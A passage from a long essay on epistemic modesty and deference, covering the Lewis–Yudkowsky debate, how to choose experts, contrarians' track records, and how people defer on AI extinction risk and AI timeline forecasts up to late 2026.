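Yudkowsky also challenged a defender of modesty who had described each person's brain as a receiver no more trustworthy than anyone else's. He asked why the man did not believe in God, since most people do. The man answered, "No. Just no." Yudkowsky asked why he himself could not say the same about interpretations of quantum mechanics that he rejected. If a modest person may defer only to the US National Academy of Sciences, whose members are mostly unbelievers, then a believer may likewise defer only to priests.

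Carl Shulman, a researcher who discussed the essay with Lewis, urged him to state his credences on cases that looked difficult for modesty. Shulman suspected that Lewis would either give absurd numbers or quietly abandon his method.

| Claim | Lewis's credence | His main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | 0.1 | Able and well-informed people tend to be atheists, but some very able people believe |
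| People have free will that is incompatible with determinism | 0.1 | A fair minority of philosophers and other able people accept it |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.005 | Christianity is only one possible form of theism, and historians and other relevant experts count against the claim |
| Cold fusion has occurred | 0.00001 | Scientists overwhelmingly reject it, and its supporters seem less reliable |
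| Extrasensory perception (ESP) exists | 0.000001 | Most scientists reject it, and its researchers have a bad record of prediction |

None of these numbers is absurd. For theism, Lewis discounts majority opinion because people's beliefs aren't independent, and he discounts philosophers of religion, most of whom are theists, because believers may be more likely to enter the field. These adjustments are reasonable, but they largely determine his answer. Yudkowsky suggests that a plain average of humanity's opinions might give something like 0.8, and Lewis ends up at 0.1. Atheist intellectuals influence one another too, and Lewis doesn't say how far he discounts them for it. One reader thought his figure for ESP was too low, since scientists treat the subject as taboo and few of those who dismiss it have studied it.

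### Choosing the experts

Lewis borrows an example from the engineer Eric Drexler in which the answer depends on which experts you ask. Someone in the early 1940s asks whether explosives will become many orders of magnitude more powerful. Specialists in explosives would generally have said no, but physicists working on the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To know to ask the physicists, you had to know that the answer might depend on atomic nuclei rather than chemistry, and working that out already required much of the thinking that deference was supposed to save you.

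Lewis admits that choices like this look "increasingly insider-view-esque", meaning they draw on object-level reasons. He suggests checking whether members of one group change their minds after talking to the other, or what a third party with access to both groups decided. For example, the American and German governments both sided with the physicists. A reader objected that an ordinary person could not have found this out at the time without getting shot.

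Lewis also considers a compromise in which you work out for yourself which questions a claim depends on, then defer to experts on each. For example, astronomers once thought space travel was infeasible. They agreed with early rocket scientists about the acceleration a rocket would need, but only the rocket scientists knew whether anyone could produce it. Dividing up the problem shows you which experts to ask about each part, but it also gives a determined person more room to choose the answer. A Christian could agree with scientists that nobody rises from the dead naturally, then say that the real question is whether Jesus rose supernaturally and ask philosophers of religion instead. Lewis mentions this danger in a footnote but doesn't solve it.

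You may also choose an expert sensibly and then hear them argue badly. John Halstead discusses this in *How modest should you be*, a later post on the EA Forum. Suppose you want to know whether sleeping pills work, and you have judged Geoff and Hilda equally reliable on the question. Geoff then defends his opinion with homeopathy. If he had used homeopathic arguments about other medicines, even a proponent of modesty would have let you exclude him from the start. Halstead sees no reason why you should keep counting him as an expert just because this argument is about sleeping pills.

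Lewis had already rejected demotions of this kind in his reply about the crackpot and the mathematicians, because they entrench your own mistakes. He thought you should instead lose confidence in the reasons that led you to disagree. His critic gave the example of supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness the critic found extremely implausible. Lewis answered that he would accept it if it were the consensus among specialists, even if it looked false to him.

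The philosopher David Christensen defends a similar rule, the independence principle. When you judge how far to trust someone's opinion on a question, you should set aside your own reasoning about that question. Otherwise you could conclude that they are mistaken simply because they disagree with the answer you worked out. The principle still allows you to discount Geoff's opinion on sleeping pills, because medical research gives you grounds to reject homeopathy whatever you think about sleeping pills. A reader of Halstead's post added that experts broadly agree about homeopathy, so a person who discounts Geoff's opinion may still be deferring to experts.

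The dispute is about cases where your only complaint against a peer is the argument you disagree about. Halstead says his reason for no longer treating Geoff as a peer is that Geoff's reasoning is bad, not that Halstead believes it is bad. If Halstead were wrong about the reasoning, he would still want to treat Geoff as a peer. But a mercantilist, who wants to restrict imports and thinks all trade economists are fools, could say the same. Halstead replies that the mercantilist is reasoning badly, which is true but doesn't help people find out whether they are in the mercantilist's position.

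A more useful test is how often you would find the other person's argument bad if you were the one who was mistaken. With homeopathy this would hardly ever happen, so Geoff's bad argument is evidence against him, and Halstead is right about that case. In a long dispute between able philosophers it would happen nearly always, so your low opinion of the other side's argument is almost no evidence about who is wrong, and Lewis is right about supervaluationism.

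Halstead advises filtering the experts before deferring to them. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, excludes studies with weak methods and then gives great weight to what the better ones find. David Roodman took a similar approach to reviewing how saving lives affects birth rates, leaving out comparisons between countries and relying more on studies that came closer to experiments. Both put a lot of skilled work into the filtering, and Halstead doesn't suggest that just anyone could do it quickly.

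Shulman argues more generally, in a comment on Lewis's essay, that deciding who counts as a peer or superior takes "a lot of information and understanding" and often means studying the question itself. One of his examples is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which the unobserved parts of the wave function are as real as the world we see. Physicists disagree about it, but they have published their arguments, and Shulman thinks some apparent rivals are either many-worlds under another name or refusals to answer. He adds that people who believed in unseen things of a familiar kind, such as distant lands and planets around other stars, have often turned out to be right. You can use that record to decide which physicists to trust, but only after learning enough physics to see that it applies. Shulman's approach still includes deference, but deferring doesn't save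 much effort on a disputed question.

### Who has the better record?

In the comments, Lewis reduced his disagreement with Yudkowsky to two claims. The first is that experts are often so badly placed to find the truth that a reasonable outsider could do better. The second is that outsiders can reliably tell when this is so. Both must be true before anyone can confidently bet against a consensus, and Lewis thinks the track records of well-known contrarians count against the second.

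To Lewis, the best contrarians look like an "epistemic venture capitalist", whose bold guesses are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than right. The trained dissenter with a 25% chance of being right would be one. If one attacked a consensus, Lewis would become less confident in it and might think the idea worth investigating, but he would not adopt it. He also credits the philosopher William MacAskill with the point that some contrarians with good records have merely been lucky.

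One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong record, which was evidence against modesty. Lewis saw one big success, on AI, and little else. He said that specialists in subjects such as free will, animal consciousness and quantum mechanics were usually unimpressed by what rationalists wrote about them. Another commenter said that this didn't match his conversations with physicists. The defender answered that new ideas can take decades to spread through a field, so specialists' indifference proves little. Lewis pointed out that philosophers had known similar approaches for up to a century, through the logical positivists and W. V. Quine, without being widely persuaded. He conceded that the specialists' reaction is consistent both with the rationalists being wrong and with specialists being slow to accept good ideas. It therefore can't show whether rationalists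 outperform specialists unless you already trust the specialists.

Questions with definite answers make a fairer test, but they have provided little evidence. Yudkowsky lists his support for Gary Taubes's theory of obesity among the contrarian claims he got badly wrong. Critics also quote his joke about his "amazing bet-losing capability", which is weaker evidence than it sounds. He made it after losing bets in 2016 on a computer's Go match and the American presidential election. Both times he had sided with superforecasters, the most accurate participants in large forecasting tournaments, so the bets were hardly contrarian. Shulman credits Yudkowsky with several striking successes but thinks he expects institutions to fail more often than they do.

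A commenter suggested that Yudkowsky enter a forecasting tournament himself. Past tournaments give some support to both sides. Superforecasters beat other participants year after year, so some people can rightly trust their own judgement over a crowd's. But a careful average of many forecasts beats nearly every individual, including most superforecasters.

The Covid-19 pandemic was a much more public test. In April 2020 Lewis told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation for effective altruists, that many of them had recognised the danger well before most people did. But he also said that a "miasma of obnoxious stupidity" surrounded much of their discussion, with people rediscovering facts from epidemiology textbooks and recommending policies without reading the research. Some promoted cloth masks, for example, without mentioning a trial in which healthcare workers who wore them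 did worse than the control group. Many in the control group wore medical masks, so the trial could not show that cloth masks did harm, but Lewis still saw it as a reason for caution.

He was equally critical of those who attacked the British government for being slow to suppress the virus. He said its scientific advisers' papers showed that they had been weeks ahead of the amateur discussion, and that critics who proved right had been right by chance, like a stopped clock. One of those critics later objected to the comparison. The critic had called the policy wrong a day or two before the government reversed it, after comparing death rates across outbreaks and working out which countries were testing enough people to give reliable figures. The critic added that, according to the public inquiry, the advisers had assessed only the options politicians gave them, which did not include a lockdown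 until very late.

Other readers pointed to the experts' own failures. The World Health Organization took about two years to say plainly that the virus was airborne, and meanwhile people were washing their groceries. Specialists in airborne particles had pressed it to say so from the start. An outsider who listened to them would have been right by deferring to a better-chosen group, much as Yudkowsky had done with Sumner. On masks, one reader argued that people who followed the amateurs would have been safer than people who followed Lewis. Another replied that this judged the advice by the outcome rather than by the evidence available in April 2020. Lewis had leaned slightly towards medical masks for the public and was undecided only about cloth ones.

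Several years later, Lewis was less sure that the pandemic supported his view. Rationalists had also made mistakes about transmission, such as sterilising their groceries, and effective altruists had put copper tape in their buildings, but he guessed that both communities corrected their mistakes before most of public health did. He thought this gave opponents of modesty promising material, though it might not survive a closer look. He still held his view because one disease could not show who does better across every field, and he thought that broader comparison would be even harder to make.

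## What deference implies for choosing causes and for beliefs about AI risk

### The charge against effective altruists

Lewis ends his essay by criticizing the effective altruists he wrote it for. He says they overrule outside specialists too readily, yet agree with a few "thought leaders" of their own to a degree "approaching fawning obeisance". He would at least expect some new ideas if they were all eccentrics pushing rival theories, but he sees them gathered around one eccentric view.

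Much of the damage Lewis describes is wasted work. Someone spends six months deriving a scoring rule that is already in a standard paper, or a group runs an evaluation whose data are worthless for a reason they could have found by searching for "study design". He wants more specialists, because he thinks it takes years to have anything useful to say about a hard subject and that the community has too many people who cover many subjects but know little about them.

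Lewis was reluctant to name offenders, so readers had to check the charge against their own experience. One commenter didn't recognise the obeisance Lewis described. He said that effective altruists had a reputation for being combative, and that some of their most prominent figures were arguing against relying too heavily on utilitarianism. He had seen people defer too much to whoever their own clique respected, but he hadn't seen the community converge on a single view. He also asked what a typical member, who has no good reason to study quantum mechanics or free will in depth, should do differently.

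Another reader had seen deference in how people gave money, at least in animal advocacy. Donors think of a gift as a private decision, but as an organisation grows, other people take the support it receives as evidence that it is good. If some donors were copying earlier ones, those people are counting the earlier opinions twice.

### Facts and values

The essay doesn't rank causes, and comes closest to doing so in a footnote about God. The footnote responds to Shulman's suggestion that a credence of 0.1 in theism should change what an effective altruist does, perhaps by leading them to fund theological research in the hope of finding a way to obtain infinite value. Lewis answers that virtually no actual theists recommend this, so a modest person should doubt that it follows. Here he defers on what to do as well as on what is true.

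For most causes this is harder, because people who agree on the facts can want different things. Suppose every relevant expert agrees that a million pounds could either save 200 people from malaria or lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, the second option saves eight of them on average. If you count only people alive today, the malaria programme is the better choice. If you also count a trillion people who might live later, the second option saves another thousand lives on average, which makes it better. More expertise on malaria or extinction wouldn't settle which people to count.

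Some measurements contain hidden value judgments. A commenter pointed out that DALYs, as usually defined, treat no condition as worse than death, although some people seek euthanasia to escape their condition. An expert who ranks charities by DALYs accepts this assumption, perhaps without noticing.

Lewis applies modesty to ethics too, so you could also defer to moral philosophers about the values. He concedes that a modest person would have been slower to recognise the horror of slavery, but thinks modesty more often protects people from waves of mistaken moral feeling. But philosophers disagree about how much future people matter, so his working rule would leave you without a firm view on that question. You would know what each programme achieves and still have to decide which result you care about more.

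### What Lewis said about AI

AI came up mainly in the comments. A critic observed that effective altruists were more worried about AI than many AI researchers were. He had found the researchers' objections very weak, and complained that modesty would still move him towards their opinion. Lewis said it was tricky to judge how much expertise AI researchers had on the question, but he saw nothing wrong with moving towards the sceptics among them, because people generally do better by following experts than amateurs.

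Yet Lewis also credited the rationalists with one big win, and it was on AI. He didn't explain the win, but he probably meant that they had taken a danger seriously before most specialists did, since by his own standards he couldn't yet say that they had the probability right. This is consistent with his advice to move towards the sceptics, because a contrarian can be right to raise a subject and still exaggerate the risk. But that advice concerned the one subject where he thought outsiders had been ahead.

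A third commenter thought the disagreement was mostly about values. He cited a survey of 352 machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. He thought researchers and effective altruists gave similar probabilities, but researchers were more inclined to ignore anything less likely than about 10%, or to think extinction not vastly worse than other problems. If so, deferring to the researchers on the facts still leaves an enormous risk, since a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million deaths on average.

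### Who are the experts on AI risk?

Lewis's rule requires an expert class, and AI risk has at least three candidates. Machine learning researchers know how the systems work, safety researchers have spent the most time studying the danger, and superforecasters have the best forecasting records on other subjects.

| Group | Year | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 352 machine learning researchers | 2016 | Extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% |
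| 2,778 machine learning researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of control | 5% |
| 44 people working on long-term AI risk | 2021 | Loss of most of the future's value because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30% |
| AI specialists in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 89 superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

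The first two rows come from AI Impacts, which didn't put every question to every respondent. In its 2023 survey, machine learning researchers gave even odds that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought hard about the future.

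The safety researchers answered a survey by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who wrote to 117 people and heard back from 44. They had certainly thought about the question, but people who fear AI are more likely to go into safety research. Lewis discounts philosophers of religion for the same reason.

The last two rows come from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which was co-founded by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts exchanged arguments for months but still disagreed widely about AI. When expert classes disagree, Lewis recommends seeing who changes their mind after talking to the other side. The institute then ran something close to that test. It had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't argue for eight weeks, and hardly anyone changed their mind. The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe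 by 2100 was 0.12%. When the institute asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% for the worried group and 1% for the sceptics, so the gap wasn't due only to how it defined a catastrophe.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Across all subjects, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, but both had badly underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and AI specialists had given 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%; an AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute found no clear link between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how likely they thought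 extinction was.

Some AI researchers now think superforecasters' opinions on AI should count for almost nothing. A former employee of the forecasting site Metaculus reported that many of the superforecasters he questioned were unaware of the main arguments and uninterested in hearing them. A defender replied that predicting AI's effects also requires judgement about regulation and how fast businesses adopt new technology, and that nobody has a proven record on all of that. He added that anyone who dismisses superforecasters for reasoning badly about AI is relying on their own view of how to reason well about it.

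The institute's chief executive has said he is underwhelmed by both typical experts' and superforecasters' predictions of AI progress, and wants to identify the people who predict it well. He has also been surprised by how few experts expect AI to transform the world as soon as the heads of AI companies do. In 2025 the institute began surveying a standing panel of 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy. On average, they expected 23% of the panel to judge in 2030 that AI had followed the "rapid" scenario, in which it can outdo any human software engineer.

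The forecasting record supports giving AI specialists more weight than superforecasters on how fast AI will improve, but adjusting their forecasts toward faster progress, because even the specialists underestimated it. The record provides very little evidence about whom to believe on extinction, where the estimates differ most.

### The dispute over deferring to Yudkowsky

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. The researcher Ben Garfinkel noticed that one of Yudkowsky's essays had alarmed many people even though it contained no substantial new arguments, and concluded that they were deferring to Yudkowsky. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, published that June, Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

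Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by about 2008 or 2010. In 2008 he imagined a few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, writing an AI that would quickly take over the world. AI progress has instead depended on vast amounts of computing power and data.

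Garfinkel said that he had picked unflattering examples. He later conceded that his thesis was "importantly under-supported", because he hadn't weighed these mistakes against Yudkowsky's decades of thought and his role in developing the arguments. He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, since that person may have been too easily convinced.

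Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that people who make no bold claims avoid embarrassing mistakes, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Penalising bold people also rewards those who report beliefs they have already adjusted towards everyone else's, so you end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring. Ngo would correct for the overconfidence and then give substantial weight to Yudkowsky's worldview, including the actions that follow from it. He thought deference was mainly useful for finding out which ideas to take seriously, and that exact probabilities rarely change a decision.

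Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, replied that differences in credence about an AI catastrophe change some decisions enormously. For example, money spent on preventing a pandemic from causing human extinction makes a difference only if AI doesn't wipe everyone out anyway. Shah took Yudkowsky's credence in an AI catastrophe to be about 99.99%, which leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance that the pandemic work matters and so divides its value by 10,000. Shah's own credence was below 50%, which divides the value by less than two.

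How much this should worry a modest person depends on how they combine opinions. Suppose you give equal weight to Yudkowsky and someone whose estimate is 50%. Averaging their probabilities gives about 75%, which halves the value of the pandemic work compared with the 50% view. Multiplying their odds gives Yudkowsky's 99.99%, which cuts the value 5,000-fold. But multiplying requires independent evidence, which people who have read the same arguments hardly have.

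Ngo answered instead that you can't take Yudkowsky's probability of doom and ignore his opinion that money can do little to reduce it. In an invented example, one expert thinks doom is 99.99% likely and that a certain budget would do nothing about it. Another thinks doom is 5% likely and that the budget would remove a tenth of the danger, which lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. If you average their answers to each question separately, you get a doom probability of about 52% and a budget that removes a twentieth of the danger. You would then expect the money to lower the risk by about 2.6 points, five times as much as the more hopeful expert expects.

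This is a serious problem for Lewis, whose rule is applied to one question at a time. You can avoid it by estimating the budget's value under each expert's whole worldview and then averaging the results, which here are 0 and 0.5 points.

Ngo tried something similar on another of Shah's cases, an organisation devoted to fixing Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could work more. Ngo assumed that its value depended mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims were true, which Yudkowsky might put at 90% and Ngo at 10%. If you halve Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence and give it 30% of the weight, you get 20.5%, so taking him seriously only doubles the organisation's value. Shah called this a crazy way to estimate cost-effectiveness, since it ignores how much more the work would be worth if Yudkowsky were right. Shah had guessed that the organisation's value relative to other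 alignment work was 10,000 to 100,000 times as high on Yudkowsky's worldview as on his own. The objection weakens Ngo's arithmetic more than his principle, but the principle is hard to follow because you have to understand a worldview quite well before you can say what it implies about a particular grant.

### AI timelines in 2025 and 2026

People also defer to others on AI timelines, their estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Around the start of 2025, Ajeya Cotra, a well-known AI forecaster, wrote that she now deferred heavily to engineers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and at Redwood Research, a safety group. They understood the theoretical arguments as well as she did and had far more practical experience with the systems. She trusted AI companies' employees less because she found them less rigorous and some had already predicted human-level AI too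 early. By 2026 she was working at METR. She made a set of forecasts that January, and a month later she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the ones about software engineering already looked much too conservative.

Cotra could choose whom to follow because she knew the subject. A LessWrong post from March 2026, *why should i have opinions about ai timelines*, considers deference from the position of someone who doesn't. The writer reasoned that many cleverer people had spent thousands of hours on the question, and half-jokingly considered rolling a die to decide which of them to believe. Averaging their forecasts would be more accurate than picking one at random, for the same reason that Oliver's score beats the average of Adam's and Beatrice's. But "defer to the experts" could mean following Metaculus, Yudkowsky or a typical machine learning professor, and choosing among them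 takes judgement. The writer settled on "mindful" deference, which means learning the arguments well enough to see why the experts believe what they do and to notice when new evidence should change your mind.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how often you might have to notice a change. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. By February 2026, progress had been slower than the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures, and later raised this to 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland,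 Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that little had changed.

Then on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AIs, even if the humans were the best in the world. Before the update, Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

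Their main evidence was a single estimate. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the AI company Anthropic and concluded that its models' benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI now accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed, which implies that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. Outsiders have to take part of the argument on trust because, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR removed from the public version the evidence for its view that growth in computing power could not explain the change.

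Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many other people reconsidered their timelines after METR's report. Anyone who treats each of them as an independent source counts METR's evidence many times. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* had already warned that everything the community believes about timelines might come from the same ten or so people. The acknowledgements in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* suggest how small the circle is. The writer gives Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 only about a 6% chance, and thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion. These forecasters evidently don't all agree, but they hear one another's arguments before publishing.

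Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, expects a much longer wait. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives his median for the full automation of remote work as 2045. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

These experts disagree, so a person following Lewis's working rule shouldn't be confident of 2027 or of 2040. The two dates exaggerate the disagreement, though, because they refer to different milestones. On more similar questions, the AI Futures forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A modest person who trusted both equally would average 20% with 50%, the midpoint of the forecasters' range, and conclude that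 the chance of such AI within roughly two years was about one in three, which is much too high to ignore.

Even people who accept a wide range of possible dates for advanced AI disagree about what to do. Forethought recommends keeping slow projects going, such as writing books and founding organisations. A book with a one-in-five chance of appearing too late to matter still keeps 80% of its expected value. One commenter, who gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, thought most people should nevertheless plan for the early dates. He expected the danger to be greater if AI came soon, and thought work aimed at that case would usually still be useful if AI came later.
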